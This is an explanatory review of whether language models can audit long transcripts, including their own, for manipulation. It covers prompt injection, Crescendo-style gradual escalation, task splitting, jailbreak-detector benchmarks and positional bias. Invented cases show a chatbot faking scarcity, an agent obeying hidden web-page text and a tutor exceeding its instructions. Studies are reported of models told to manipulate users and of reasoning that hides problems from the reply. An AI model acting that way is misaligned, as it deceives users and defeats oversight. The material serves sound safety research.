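# Can Language Models Reliably Audit Their Own Long Transcripts for Manipulation?

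## What self-review is and what it would have to get right

In self-review, a language model examines a conversation it took part in. A language model is a program that generates text piece by piece, each piece depending on the text before it, and products such as ChatGPT and Claude let people converse with one. These conversations can become very long. Someone may discuss a house purchase in one chat over several weeks, or an agent, meaning a model that can also run programs, open web pages and send messages, may take hundreds of steps on a task unsupervised. Afterwards, the person responsible may want to know whether anyone in the exchange manipulated anyone else, and the quickest way to find out is to ask the model to review the whole conversation.

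Models already check their own work in other ways. *Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) mentions coding agents that write a change to a program and then review it. Manipulation is harder to check for because it may not appear in any single message. In gradual escalation, someone steers a conversation toward a harmful result through steps that each look acceptable given the last, so a reader who checks the messages one at a time may find nothing to object to.

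### What a model receives when it rereads

A transcript is the full record of a conversation or agent session. It includes the user's messages, the model's replies, and any tool calls (requests to an outside program, such as a web search) with their results. The Model Spec (OpenAI, 2025), a public statement of how OpenAI's models should behave, describes a conversation as a list of messages, each with a role that records its source. System messages come from OpenAI, developer messages from whoever built the application, user messages from the person typing, assistant messages from the model and tool messages from programs. A turn is one side's contribution before the other side continues.

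Before the model processes any of this, a program called a tokenizer splits the text into tokens, which can be whole words, parts of words or punctuation marks. OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens* gives a rule of thumb for English of four characters, or three-quarters of a word, per token. The ratio varies between models. According to Anthropic's specification page *Claude Fable 5.1*, a million tokens come to roughly 555,000 words on its current tokenizer and about 750,000 on the previous one. Two experiments "at 200,000 tokens" may therefore involve different amounts of text.

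Anthropic's *Context windows* defines the context window as all the text a model can draw on while it generates a response, including the response itself. The newest Claude models have windows of a million tokens, enough for a text about as long as *War and Peace*.

A chat model receives the whole conversation again at every turn rather than remembering what went before. Anthropic's *Using the Messages API* describes Claude's programming interface as "stateless", meaning that the calling program sends the full history with each request. OpenAI likewise treats each request for text as independent. Both companies also offer to store earlier messages on their own servers so the developer doesn't have to resend them, but the old text still goes into the model as input, and OpenAI bills for it each time. If each user message and its reply total 1,000 tokens, the request for the 200th reply carries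 close to 200,000 tokens, and the model has then received the user's opening message 200 times.

When a user asks a model to reread a conversation, for example by typing "look back over our conversation and tell me whether either of us manipulated the other", the application sends the same history it would send with any other message, with the question at the end. The model has no separate memory of the conversation to consult. Most chat models process text in one direction, so their encoding of each token is not affected by later tokens. A question at the end can therefore affect how the model uses the earlier text while writing its answer, but not how it encoded that text. If the question comes before the transcript, it can affect both.

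Under the same mechanism, "the model's own turns" are the passages with the assistant role, whether or not the model wrote them. Anthropic and OpenAI both allow developers to insert assistant messages they wrote themselves. An experimenter can therefore give a model a conversation it never took part in, formatted as if it had.

A model also cannot reread text that is missing from its input. According to OpenAI's Model Spec, when a ChatGPT conversation outgrows the context window, the system truncates it, favouring the newest and most relevant material, and the user may not know which parts the model can still see. Another remedy is compaction, which replaces the earlier part of a long session with a summary so that the session can continue. Anthropic's *How large is the context window on paid Claude plans* describes such a step in the Claude app, which also keeps the full chat history. OpenAI's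 version for developers replaces the earlier text with an encrypted item that people cannot read. Many models also reason in text before they reply, and for some older Claude models Anthropic's system removes that reasoning from the history on later turns. A person may therefore see a complete conversation on the screen while the model works from only part of it.

### Three kinds of manipulation

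A user can manipulate the model. For example, the maker of a crossword app might instruct its chatbot to give hints but never answers. A player asks for a hint, then a plainer one, then whether the word begins with M, then whether the next letter is A. Forty messages later, the player has the whole grid. No question goes much further than the one before it, so the evidence is how much more the chatbot gives away at the end than at the start.

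The model can also manipulate a user. Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution* (2026), which sets out how Claude should behave, defines manipulation as an attempt to influence someone's beliefs or actions through "illegitimate means that bypass their rational agency". Legitimate means include evidence, demonstrations and sound arguments, as well as appeals to emotion or self-interest that are accurate and relevant. For example, a customer might ask a camping shop's chatbot which of two tents would suit a weekend by a lake. The chatbot praises the customer's eye for quality and says the more expensive tent has almost sold out, when the stock list shows sixty. The remark about stock would have been fair if only two were left, so a reviewer may need the stock list as well as the chatbot's wording. It may also need to know what the customer asked for, because the constitution does not consider Claude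 dishonest when it writes a sales pitch on request and both sides know that it is one.

In the remaining case, the manipulator is outside the conversation. An agent is comparing prices at three bakeries, and one bakery's web page contains a hidden instruction, in white text on a white background, for AI assistants to rank that bakery first. The agent ranks it first, although it is the most expensive. Specialists call this prompt injection. Under Anthropic's constitution, Claude should treat instructions inside documents and search results as information, not as commands, and OpenAI's Model Spec gives tool messages no authority by default. An auditor has to find both the planted instruction and the point where it changed the agent's conduct.

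A model that reviews itself has to find different things in these cases. In the tent case, it has to find fault with its own conduct. In the crossword and bakery cases, someone else did the manipulating, but the model still has to notice that its replies went along with it. The cases can also overlap, as when planted text leads an agent to mislead its user. Whoever orders the audit also has to decide whether a failed attempt counts as manipulation. Otherwise, if the crossword player pesters for answers and gets only hints, two reviewers who agree on every fact may still give opposite verdicts.

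### Ways of setting up the review

The simplest design is in-conversation review, in which the audit request is the next message in the conversation being reviewed. Earlier messages keep their roles and therefore their authority. OpenAI's Model Spec ranks developer instructions above user instructions, so if the camping shop has told its chatbot never to discuss stock levels, that instruction still applies when the customer asks the chatbot to review the conversation honestly.

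In fresh-context review, somebody opens a new session and supplies the transcript as a document. A line such as "from now on, treat everything I ask as part of a game" was a standing instruction in the original conversation, but in the new session it is quoted evidence. The reviewer may be the same model, in which case this is still self-review, or a different one. A monitor is a model whose task is to read transcripts, whoever wrote them, and flag harmful or manipulated behaviour. Experiments with monitors that read other models' transcripts can provide a good deal of evidence about length and subtle patterns, but no direct evidence about how a model treats its own turns.

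Khullar and colleagues built their experiments around this difference. They kept an action, such as a code change, the same and varied where it appeared: in a user message of a new session, in an earlier assistant message followed by a request for a rating, or in the same reply as the rating. The second arrangement corresponds to in-conversation review. They also varied whether the model was judging text it had just generated (on-policy) or text from another source (off-policy), which the layout might still present as the model's own.

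Review methods also differ in how much of the transcript the reviewer gets at once. In piece-by-piece review, software cuts the transcript into segments, the reviewer judges each one, and a rule combines the verdicts, such as flagging the whole transcript if any segment looks bad. In review from a summary, the reviewer judges a shortened, model-written account. Either method can be used with any reviewer. Review from a summary can also happen by accident. If compaction has replaced the first half of a transcript with a summary, a user who asks the model to reread everything may get a verdict based on that summary and the full text of the second half.

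### Measuring a reviewer

Suppose that a reviewer goes through 100 transcripts, of which 10 contain manipulation and 90 do not. All the figures are invented.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manipulated | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| Harmless | 9 | 81 | 90 |
| Total | 17 | 83 | 100 |

Recall is the share of manipulated transcripts that the reviewer flags, here 8 of 10, or 80%. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless transcripts that it flags, 9 of 90, or 10%. Precision is the share of flagged transcripts that are manipulated, 8 of 17, or 47%. So more than half of the transcripts this reviewer flags are harmless, even though it catches most of the manipulation and rarely flags a harmless transcript.

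Precision depends heavily on how common manipulation is. If the same reviewer checks 1,000 transcripts, 10 of them manipulated, and its rates stay the same, it flags 8 of the manipulated transcripts and 99 of the 990 harmless ones. Precision falls to about 7%. For someone with a single conversation and a single verdict, precision is the figure that matters after a "yes". After a "no", the relevant figure is the share of unflagged transcripts that are manipulated, which is 2 of 83 in the table.

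Many reviewers return a score, say from 0 to 10, and the analyst picks the threshold for a flag. Lowering the threshold raises both recall and the false-positive rate. AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) doesn't depend on a single threshold. It is the chance that the reviewer scores a random manipulated transcript as worse than a random harmless one, with ties counting half; 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The table's 10 manipulated and 90 harmless transcripts form 10 × 90 = 900 pairs. If the reviewer says only yes or no, the manipulated transcript is rated worse in 8 × 81 = 648 pairs and tied in (8 × 9) + (2 × 81) = 234, so the AUROC is (648 + 234/2) / 900 = 0.85.

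A reviewer can have a good AUROC but poor recall. If a prompt change lowers every score by three points, the transcripts stay in the same order and the AUROC doesn't change, but at the old threshold the reviewer may now miss most of the manipulated transcripts.

All these measures require knowing which transcripts are truly manipulated, which experimenters can ensure by planting the manipulation themselves. The measures also count whole transcripts, so a reviewer that flags the tent conversation because of an innocent joke about bears, and misses the false claim about stock, still scores a hit.

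### Six premises

Anyone who accepts a model's verdict on its own long transcript relies on six premises.

1. The reviewer recognises manipulation. Given a passage that contains it, the reviewer can tell it from ordinary persuasion, haggling or play, and it leaves harmless passages alone.
2. It sees patterns spread over many turns. It can set the crossword player's third message beside the fortieth and notice how far the conversation has moved.
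3. It reads all parts of the text equally well. The false claim about the tents has the same chance of detection at the start of the input, in the middle and at the end.
4. What it receives is complete. No truncation, summary or missing tool result has removed something on which the verdict depends.
5. It judges its own turns as it would judge another's. The same words get the same verdict whether they stand in an assistant message or in a stranger's transcript.
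6. It reports what it finds. A model that reasons in text before it answers could note a problem there and leave it out of the reply, and some of OpenAI's models keep that reasoning hidden from the user or show it only in summary.

The reviewer catches manipulation reliably only if all six premises hold. If each held for nine in ten manipulated transcripts, and failures were independent, the reviewer would flag about 53% of those transcripts (0.9⁶). Real failures are unlikely to be independent, so the figure only illustrates how moderate weaknesses compound. The fifth premise is not needed when a different model does the reviewing, but the other five still are.

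The customer has to rely more on the premises when the model's answer is "no" than when it is "yes." If the answer is that the chatbot invented a shortage in its twelfth message, the customer can look up the message and check the stock. If the answer is that nobody manipulated anybody, the customer has no passage to look up and can rely only on the premises.

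## Recognising manipulation and gradual escalation

A reviewer can read a dialogue of a dozen messages in full, with no messages missing or buried in the middle. If it still makes mistakes, it probably lacks one or both of the abilities that the first two premises assume, which are recognising manipulation and seeing a pattern spread over several turns. In most of the tests below, a model reads conversations between people or between other models.

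### What counts as manipulation

Researchers define manipulation in overlapping ways. *SELF-PERCEPT* (Khanna, Seth and colleagues, 2025) describes it as a deceptive tactic for controlling someone's thoughts or emotions for personal gain. Anthropic's constitution doesn't require the manipulator to gain anything. If a woman invents a statistic to frighten her brother into seeing a dentist, she meets Anthropic's definition because she has bypassed his judgement, even though she gains nothing. *CogManip* (Yue, Yan and colleagues, 2026) adds that the influence is covert and serves a goal the manipulator already had. A labeller using a definition like that has to infer a speaker's intent from their words.

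Khanna and colleagues asked people to label manipulation in 220 dialogues, a collection they call MultiManip. The dialogues come from transcripts of *Survivor*, a television contest in which players vote one another out. A language model first picked out passages that might contain manipulation. Five college students then decided whether each dialogue contained any and, if so, which of 11 techniques the speakers used. The majority view became the label.

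The students' agreement, measured by kappa, was 0.429. Kappa is 0 when labellers agree no more often than they would by chance and 1 when they always agree. For example, if two labellers would agree on half the dialogues by chance but actually agree on three-quarters, kappa is 0.5. The students found anger and shaming fairly easy to label but struggled with accusation, denial and feigned innocence. An honest denial and a manipulative one can use the same words and differ only in what the speaker knows.

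People agree more when the label refers to a definite event. In *Toward Safety-Aware AI Agents in Realistic Social Engineering Attack Scenarios* (2026), labellers looked for the round in which an agent openly recognised an attack and then kept refusing, and their kappa was 0.91. Evidence from outside the dialogue probably helps too. In *What People Choose Not to Say* (2026), a benchmark of how people manipulate information in conversation, two graduate students who had the full supporting evidence reached 0.782 on 100 samples. By contrast, two trained raters in *The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026) scored from 1 to 5 how manipulative a model had been toward real people, and gave the same score to only 6 of 17 conversations.

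A reviewer's answer to "did the chatbot misstate the stock?" is therefore easier to check than its answer to "was anyone manipulated?" Disagreement among labellers also makes a model's score less informative. If the five students split three to two over a dialogue, a model that gives the minority's label counts as wrong.

### How well models spot it in short dialogues

Khanna and colleagues tested two models on naming the manipulation techniques in each dialogue, which is harder than judging whether manipulation is present. Given no examples, OpenAI's GPT-4o reached an accuracy of 27%, and Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta, reached 11%. Their own method has the model list what each person says and does, including any mismatch between words and conduct, before inferring what the speakers intend. This raised GPT-4o's accuracy to 42% and Llama's to 30%.

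Those models are now old, but some newer ones have also done badly. In *Unknown Unknowns* (2026), language models judged text written by other models, some of which had hidden intentions such as emotional manipulation. OpenAI's o3 missed 52% of the manipulative texts. Claude Opus 4 wrongly flagged 66% of the innocuous ones, although some of the judges' false positives arose because the test allowed only one type of manipulation per text. Models that reason before answering had no consistent advantage. All the judges did much better when the prompt named the type of manipulation to look for. Someone ordering an audit could therefore ask about false scarcity, flattery and invented authority by name, but would then depend on having listed the right types.

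*CogManip* studies how models manipulate users over several turns. Yue and colleagues assembled 1,000 scenarios in which a user wants advice, such as whether to buy a new smartwatch or last year's model. They ran 13 models through every scenario for four turns, with GPT-4o playing the user. Each model received a hidden goal and a description of the user's weaknesses, and had to write private notes on its strategy before each reply. The results therefore show how models behave when told to steer a user, which may differ greatly from how they behave unprompted.

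GPT-4o also judged all 13,000 dialogues, scoring each from 0 to 10 on 15 strategies, including false urgency, fabrication and emotional blackmail. It could read the notes as well as the replies. Under its instructions, even one superfluous expression of sympathy counted if the notes revealed a plan behind it. An auditor who has only the visible conversation lacks these notes, which are the most direct evidence of intent.

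To check the judge, Yue and colleagues had 14 people score 1,680 of the dialogues, two per dialogue. Some people's totals ranged from 0 to 120, while the judge's lay mostly between 20 and 40, so the researchers rescaled everyone's scores to the same average and spread. The judge's scores then correlated with the human scores at 0.459. That looks modest, since it means the judge's scores account for about a fifth of the variation in the human ones, though Yue and colleagues call it strong evidence that the judge is reliable. In *The Hidden Puppet Master*, a model given the human raters' instructions did slightly better, with a correlation of 0.57, on a much smaller sample.

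How often a model manipulates in one setting may also be a poor guide to how often it does so in another. In *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent*, Zaman, Nordby and Heiding (2026) tested six leading models on 13,590 scenarios in six environments, ranging from negotiation to agent work. They ranked the models by how often they manipulated in each environment, and the average correlation between the rankings was 0.055, close to zero.

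Even within CogManip's four turns, models tended to blur definitions and agree with the user's mistakes early on, invent facts and authorities in the middle, and use dependence and emotional pressure near the end. A reviewer that looked only at the last reply might notice the pressure but would miss the invented fact it rested on.

### Gradual escalation

The idea behind gradual escalation is older than language models. In 1966 the psychologists Jonathan Freedman and Scott Fraser found that people who had agreed to a small request were more likely to agree to a larger one later. *TRACE* (Miah, Anika and colleagues, 2026) cites that work as the basis for some of the warning signs its system looks for.

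The best-known gradual escalation attack on language models is Crescendo, which Mark Russinovich, Ahmed Salem and Ronen Eldan described in 2024. The attacker opens with innocuous requests and builds on the model's answers until the model produces something it would have refused at the outset. Researchers now use Crescendo as a standard test. Ozmen and Majumdar (2026), in *PsychoPass*, ran 7,525 such attacks on four models and succeeded in 69.6% of them. The successful attacks took 3.3 turns on average, so gradual escalation can be short. Other studies report different success rates, but *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey, does not compare them because the studies differ in their harmful goals, turn limits, target models, judges and stopping rules.

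Mishra, Chukkapalli and Naik (2026), in *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems*, give a formal definition of the wider problem, which they call conversational risk accumulation. Let *g* be a risk score that depends on one turn alone, and *G* a score that also takes the earlier turns into account. A conversation shows accumulated risk if it meets three conditions:

- the conversation as a whole breaks a rule;
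- the highest value of *g* over all its turns stays below the threshold for flagging a turn;
- some scoring method *G* that uses the history does reach the threshold for flagging a conversation.

An invented example shows how the two scores can differ. A homework app has a chatbot tutor with instructions to help pupils with their essays but never to write them. One pupil makes six requests, and the tutor grants them all. Both scores run from 0 to 10, and a score of 5 or more triggers a flag.

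| Turn | The pupil's request | This turn alone | Conversation so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | What makes a good opening sentence? | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | Could you show me one, say about rivers? | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | My essay is about volcanoes. What would one look like for that? | 2 | 2 |
| 4 | What sort of sentence could come next? | 1 | 4 |
| 5 | Can you show me how the paragraph would end? | 2 | 6 |
| 6 | And the same again for the next two paragraphs? | 3 | 9 |

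No single turn scores above 3, so a turn-by-turn filter lets the whole conversation through. Lowering its threshold to 3 would catch the sixth turn, but would also flag pupils who ask for two more practice paragraphs for good reasons. Adding up the scores doesn't work either, because a harmless conversation of sixty turns scoring 1 each would total 60. A reader of the whole conversation can see that the tutor has written three paragraphs of the pupil's essay, although no message asked for an essay. Much of that evidence is in the tutor's replies.

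The conversation is still ambiguous at the third turn, since many pupils learn from examples. Real attacks also tend to look ambiguous at the start. *THRD* (2026), a defence that scores risk across turns, gave about half of attack conversations a middling score of 2 to 3 on the first turn. From the second turn onward, the share that scored above 4 climbed from 69% to 85% and then to 92%. Even at the sixth turn, nobody can be sure that the pupil planned any of this. A reviewer could reasonably report that the tutor broke its instructions and leave open whether the pupil manipulated it.

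Gradual escalation is easy to confuse with two other patterns, which leave different evidence. One is splitting a task into harmless parts. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) defines this as dividing a harmful goal into requests that achieve it only together. The pupil might ask for a paragraph on magma, another on ash clouds and another on Pompeii, each as a separate example, and then paste them together. The last request is no bolder than the first, so a reviewer who looks for escalating requests will find nothing. The reviewer has to combine the answers to see what they achieve. An attacker can make this harder by mixing in unrelated requests.

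The other pattern is one bad turn in a harmless conversation. A pupil practises French verbs for thirty turns, asks once for a finished essay on volcanoes, gets it and goes back to the verbs. Turn-by-turn scoring suits this case because all the evidence is in one turn. A reader who forms an overall impression may do worse, since nearly all the turns are about verbs.

### A test on 14,038 conversations

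*Scalable Hierarchical Attention Transformers for Multi-Turn Jailbreak Detection in Long Conversations* (Hu, Salih and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest test of reading conversations as a whole. A jailbreak is a successful attempt to make a model produce something its rules forbid, although some of the datasets the paper draws on also count failed attempts. The benchmark has 5,856 jailbreak conversations and 8,182 safe ones, some of which are meant to resemble attacks, for example with questions that grow steadily more complex.

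| Reviewer | Recall | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B, last four turns only | 36.2% | 3.4% |
| Llama 3.3 70B, whole conversation, majority of three judgements | 37.0% | 3.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 59.1% | 3.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 66.1% | 4.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 78.3% | 5.8% |
| Small trained detector | 92.1% | 2.8% |

The two Llama rows are nearly identical, even though in the second the model read the whole conversation and judged it separately for the user's intent, the potential harm and known jailbreak patterns. A reviewer can therefore have all the evidence in its input and still not connect it. The Claude models also read whole conversations but did much better, and each newer one caught more attacks. Opus 4.7 still missed more than a fifth of them, about 1,270 conversations.

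The small detector that beat them all works at two levels. At the lower level, a text encoder, which can't write replies, converts each turn separately into lists of numbers, one summarising the whole turn and one describing each token. At the upper level, a second network receives the summaries in order, with markers for position and speaker, and compares every turn with every other. It can also use the descriptions of individual tokens, so it can take into account both the overall course of a conversation and a particular phrase. It then outputs a probability that the conversation is a jailbreak.

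Hu and colleagues removed parts of the detector to see what each one contributed. When it could no longer look back at individual tokens, recall barely changed, at 90.8%, but the false-positive rate rose from 2.8% to 5.1%. They explain that this version mistook some harmless instructional conversations for attacks because those conversations also progress step by step. When they replaced the whole upper level with a plain average of the turn summaries, recall fell to 75.6%. An average keeps no information about the order of the turns, so a detector could recognise about three-quarters of these attacks without knowing how the conversation had developed. The benchmark therefore only partly tests whether a detector can recognise patterns over time.

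Opus 4.7 caught 78.3% of Hu and colleagues' 5,856 jailbreaks, but the paper doesn't report recall for each type of attack. Going by its descriptions of the sources, about 1,920 of the jailbreaks are gradual escalations, 729 are single bad turns in harmless conversations, and only 94 clearly involve splitting a task into parts. Most of the rest use tactics such as role-play, claims of authority or a closing request to rewrite earlier answers as something harmful. Opus 4.7's recall on gradual escalations could be anywhere from about 34%, if all its misses were of that type, to 100%, if none were. The true figure is presumably somewhere in between.

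These conversations are also short, despite the paper's title. They average 1,962 tokens and half have eight turns or fewer, so the figures don't measure performance on transcripts a hundred times as long, where recall can fall further. No model reviewed its own conversation, because the transcripts came from public collections or the researchers' own generators. Hu and colleagues work for Zscaler, which sells security software, and the best result came from a system they built. This doesn't make the Claude figures wrong, but an independent test would be useful. Claude's results improved steadily from Sonnet 4 to Opus 4.7, the newest Claude model they tested, so current models probably catch more.

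The detector's lead over Claude warrants more caution. The detector was trained on 98,626 labelled conversations that cover much the same kinds of attack as the test, while the Claude models had no such training. Hu and colleagues removed test conversations that matched training ones, including any with the same first or last user message, but this did not remove the overlap in kinds of attack. More than half of the test attacks came from generators, and the detector may have learned some of their style.

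Mishra and colleagues tested whether a detector can recognise types of attack it wasn't trained on. They built eight-turn conversations of three kinds, each with a harmless counterpart on the same topic, then trained a small detector on two kinds at a time and tested it on the third. Its AUROC was a perfect 1.0 on attacks that wear down a model's refusals, but 0.447, slightly worse than guessing, on attacks that split a task across turns. On the third kind, in which a user collects harmless facts about a person until they add up to something sensitive, its AUROC was 0, meaning it rated every harmful conversation as safer than every harmless one.

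GPT-4o-mini, a small general model, scored 1.0 on all three kinds just by reading the full conversations. This is encouraging for non-specialist reviewers, but the researchers had produced the conversations from templates, which probably made them easy. Meta's safety classifier, Llama Guard 3, scored almost perfectly on a reworded version of the same conversations but only 0.695 on attacks written by people.

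### Tracking drift across turns

Some researchers measure how a conversation changes from turn to turn instead of asking a model to judge the whole text. *DeepContext* (2026) converts each turn into numbers and feeds them to a network that keeps a running record of the user's apparent intent. The method is fast enough to use during a conversation, so a system can intervene before harm is done.

Noticing that a conversation has changed seems easier than deciding whether the change is sinister. In *ConvoDrift* (2026), Google's Gemini 3 Flash agreed closely with human labellers on whether a conversation's tone had shifted (kappa = 0.888). Sinister changes are harder to identify because ordinary conversations also change, for example from a question about pasta to a discussion of divorce.

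One of the simplest methods Mishra and colleagues tested scores a conversation by the turn that moves furthest from the user's original purpose. It separated two of their three kinds of attack from harmless conversations almost perfectly. The third kind was the slow collection of facts about a person. There, the harmless conversation drifted further than the attack in every pair, so the method ranked every pair the wrong way round. Its AUROC over all three kinds was 0.553, barely above the 0.5 expected from guessing.

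A drift measure can also score well for irrelevant reasons. Ozmen and Majumdar treated each conversation as a path through a space in which similar messages lie close together, and used the path's shape to predict whether a Crescendo attack would succeed. Their first AUROC was 0.991, but almost all of it came from length. Successful attacks stopped early, while failed ones ran to the eight-turn limit, so the number of turns revealed the outcome. When they compared only conversations cut to six turns, the AUROC fell to between 0.65 and 0.70. This was still better than Llama Guard 4, which did no better than chance on the opening turns. Both classes were attacks, so even the corrected figures don't measure how well the method distinguishes attacks from innocent conversations.

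A detector's measured accuracy also depends on which harmless conversations it is tested on. *Does the Unsafe Gradient Survive a Conversation?* (Sheta, Deuja and colleagues, 2026) tested a detector that examines a model's internal response to the user's messages. Its AUROC was 0.98 when the harmless conversations were clean, artificial ones on subjects such as cooking and travel. The AUROC fell to 0.76 when real user conversations replaced them, and a threshold chosen on the artificial set flagged more than 90% of the real ones. This is less of a concern for Hu and colleagues' benchmark, because its safe examples include thousands of real conversations.

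Sheta and colleagues also found that their detector scored successful Crescendo attacks about the same as harmless conversations, or lower. The detector reads only the user's messages, which a skilful attacker keeps innocuous while the harmful content appears in the model's replies. A model reviewing its own conversation can also read those replies, which should help if it examines them as critically as the user's messages.

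Sometimes the model itself causes the escalation, without producing any forbidden content. In *Do You Feel Comfortable?*, Park, Afroogh and colleagues (2025) studied chatbots that deepen a user's distress by repeatedly affirming it. Llama Guard 3 had an AUROC of only 0.588 on dialogues with this kind of emotional risk. Their method, which tracks how likely a model is to choose emotionally negative words as it writes, reached 0.670. It has trouble telling genuine comfort from harm, because a comforting reply such as "I understand why you feel hopeless" contains the same sort of words as a harmful one.

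A reviewer may correctly flag a conversation but fail to identify where it went wrong. Pramod and colleagues tested 17 monitor set-ups on about 6,200 agent transcripts. The best had an AUROC of 0.95 for distinguishing split-task attacks from harmless work. When the researchers counted a flag as correct only if it fell between the agent's first harmful commitment and the completion of the harmful goal, every monitor did poorly. This makes even a "yes" verdict less useful, because a user who wants to check it needs to know which passage to read.

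In the same experiments, monitors asked to judge the agent's actions detected attacks hidden in web pages and other tool results with an AUROC of 0.99, compared with 0.52 for monitors asked to look for harmful content. In the bakery case, a reviewer should therefore ask why the agent ranked the most expensive shop first, as well as whether any page contained something suspicious.

Miah and colleagues built similar questions into the model that is having the conversation. Before each reply, their version of Llama 3.1 8B lists any warning signs so far, with gradual escalation and task splitting as separate items. It then makes the best case that the user is innocent and the best case that the user is manipulating it, rates how plausible each is, and decides whether to answer fully, cautiously or not at all. Seven attack methods succeeded 14.5% of the time on average, compared with 74.9% against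 the undefended model. The trained model still answered 93.3% of harmless requests that sounded risky.

This is closer to self-review than Hu and colleagues' test, since the model examines a conversation that includes its own replies. But the model was trained for this task on thousands of annotated examples, and it judges whether to keep helping the user, not whether it has already done something wrong.

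## Primacy, recency and the neglected middle

The tests so far show how well a reviewer recognises manipulation, but they don't test the third premise, that it does so equally well throughout a long text. A reviewer with position bias might catch the camping shop's false claim about stock in the 3rd of 200 messages and miss the same words in the 100th.

### Measuring a position effect

Researchers measure position bias by moving one fact through a long text. They put the fact at the start, ask a question that depends on it and record whether the model answers correctly. Then they move the fact further along and ask again. After repeating this with many facts and questions, they plot accuracy against position.

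Better accuracy at the start than in the middle is a primacy effect, and better accuracy at the end than in the middle is a recency effect. When a model shows both, the plot looks like a U and the fact is "lost in the middle". Veseli, Chibane and colleagues (2025), in *Positional Biases Shift as Inputs Approach Context Window Limits*, give each effect a score. If *F*, *M* and *L* are the model's accuracy with the fact first, in the middle and last, then:

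- primacy is *F* − *M*;
- recency is *L* − *M*;
- lost in the middle is the sum of the two if both are positive, and 0 otherwise.

The primacy and recency scores can be negative. A primacy score of −10 means the model did ten percentage points worse at the start than in the middle.

### The 2023 experiment

The phrase comes from *Lost in the Middle* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2023), which tested models on 2,655 questions that people had typed into Google. Each model received a set of short Wikipedia passages, only one of which contained the answer. The others covered related subjects, so the model couldn't pick out the right one by topic alone. With 20 passages, the input was about 3,000 tokens long. The table shows how often four models answered correctly, along with their scores with no passages and with only the right one.

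| Model | No passages | Answer 1st | 5th | 10th | 15th | 20th | Right passage only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 56.1% | 75.8% | 57.2% | 53.8% | 55.4% | 63.2% | 88.3% |
| Claude 1.3 | 48.3% | 59.9% | 55.9% | 56.8% | 57.2% | 60.1% | 76.1% |
| MPT-30B-Instruct | 31.5% | 53.7% | 51.8% | 52.2% | 52.7% | 56.3% | 81.9% |
| LongChat-13B | 35.0% | 68.6% | 57.4% | 55.3% | 52.5% | 55.0% | 83.4% |

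GPT-3.5-Turbo has the clearest U-shaped curve. With the tenth passage as the middle, its primacy score is 22.0 points, its recency score is 9.4 and its lost-in-the-middle score is 31.4. When the answer was in the tenth passage, the model did slightly worse than when it had no passages and relied on its training. The other models were less affected or had a different pattern. Claude 1.3 varied by only about four points across positions, and LongChat did well when the answer was at the start but no better when it was at the end than when it was in the middle.

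Liu and colleagues also tried a simpler task, in which the model had to look up one random code in a long list and return the code paired with it. Claude 1.3 was almost perfect, but GPT-3.5-Turbo and MPT still did worst when the code was in the middle of the list. Putting the request before the list as well as after it made the models almost perfect at this task but barely helped with the Wikipedia questions. A reviewer may therefore gain little from also seeing the audit question before the transcript, unless the question is about exact wording.

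### Why position matters

Most chat models are transformers, which process text in layers. At each layer, the model updates its encoding of every token by mixing in information from other tokens, and attention weights determine how much each token contributes. Researchers have proposed four causes of position bias, three in the network's design and one in its training.

One is the causal mask, the rule that a token can draw only on itself and on earlier tokens. In a text of 1,000 tokens, the first token can feed into all 1,000 encodings, but the 900th can feed into only 101. This advantage for early tokens grows from layer to layer. In a text of three tokens, if each token gives equal weight to everything it can draw on, the third token's encoding after one layer is one-third each of the first, second and third tokens. For the third token, the second layer then averages three encodings in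 which the first token has shares of 1, 1/2 and 1/3. This raises the first token's share to (1 + 1/2 + 1/3) / 3, or 61%, compared with 28% for the second token and 11% for the third. The effect is weaker in real models, which learn uneven weights and carry each token's own encoding forward from layer to layer.

Salvatore, Wang and Zhang (2025) tested this idea in a separate paper, also titled *Lost in the Middle*, by training networks to repeat lists of 64 random words. A recurrent network, which reads only from first word to last, recalled the start of the list best. T5, whose encoder reads in both directions, recalled all parts about equally well. The two networks differ in other ways too, but the result is consistent with one-way reading helping to cause primacy.

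Attention sinks also favour the start. These are tokens, usually the first few, that attract a large share of the attention weight although they carry little meaning. The usual explanation is that the weights have to add up to 1, so when nothing is relevant to part of the network, the weight still has to go somewhere, and the first token is always available. When Salvatore and colleagues disrupted the sinks in their trained models, the primacy effect disappeared and the models got worse at recalling whole lists, but their recall of the last few words didn't change.

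Position encodings, which represent each token's place in the sequence, can favour the end of the input. ALiBi lowers the attention score between two tokens in proportion to the distance between them. MPT uses ALiBi, and in the table it does best when the answer comes last. Rotary encoding, which is now more common, also tends to lower the score for distant tokens.

These schemes can't be the only cause of recency. In *Layer-wise Positional Bias in Short-Context Language Modeling*, Rahimi, Nouri and Yaghoobzadeh (2026) measured how much each word in a ten-word window contributed to a model's prediction of the next word. In all four models, the last words mattered more with each successive layer, while the first words had a smaller advantage that faded. Two of the models used rotary encoding, but the other two learned a separate encoding for each position, with no built-in preference for nearby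 tokens. Scrambling the words hardly changed the pattern. The next word in a sentence usually depends most on the last few, so the experiment shows where recency may come from but not how large it is in a long transcript.

The remaining cause is training. Salvatore and colleagues trained two GPT-2 models and a small Llama model from scratch, again on lists of 64 random nouns. One task was to recall the whole list in any order, and another was to recall only the last one to seven words. Models trained on the whole-list task recalled almost everything but tended to begin with the first words, while models trained on the last-words task favoured the end. When the researchers trained the GPT-2 models on both tasks together, accuracy over the list became U-shaped.

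The lists had no plot, topic sentences or conclusion, so the U-shaped curve can't have come from where human writers put important information. The demands of the two tasks were enough to produce it, at least in networks that read in one direction. The small Llama model still recalled nearly every word after the same training, but it began its answers from both ends of the list. A more capable model may therefore still favor the ends without making more mistakes in the middle, at least when the input is only 64 words long.

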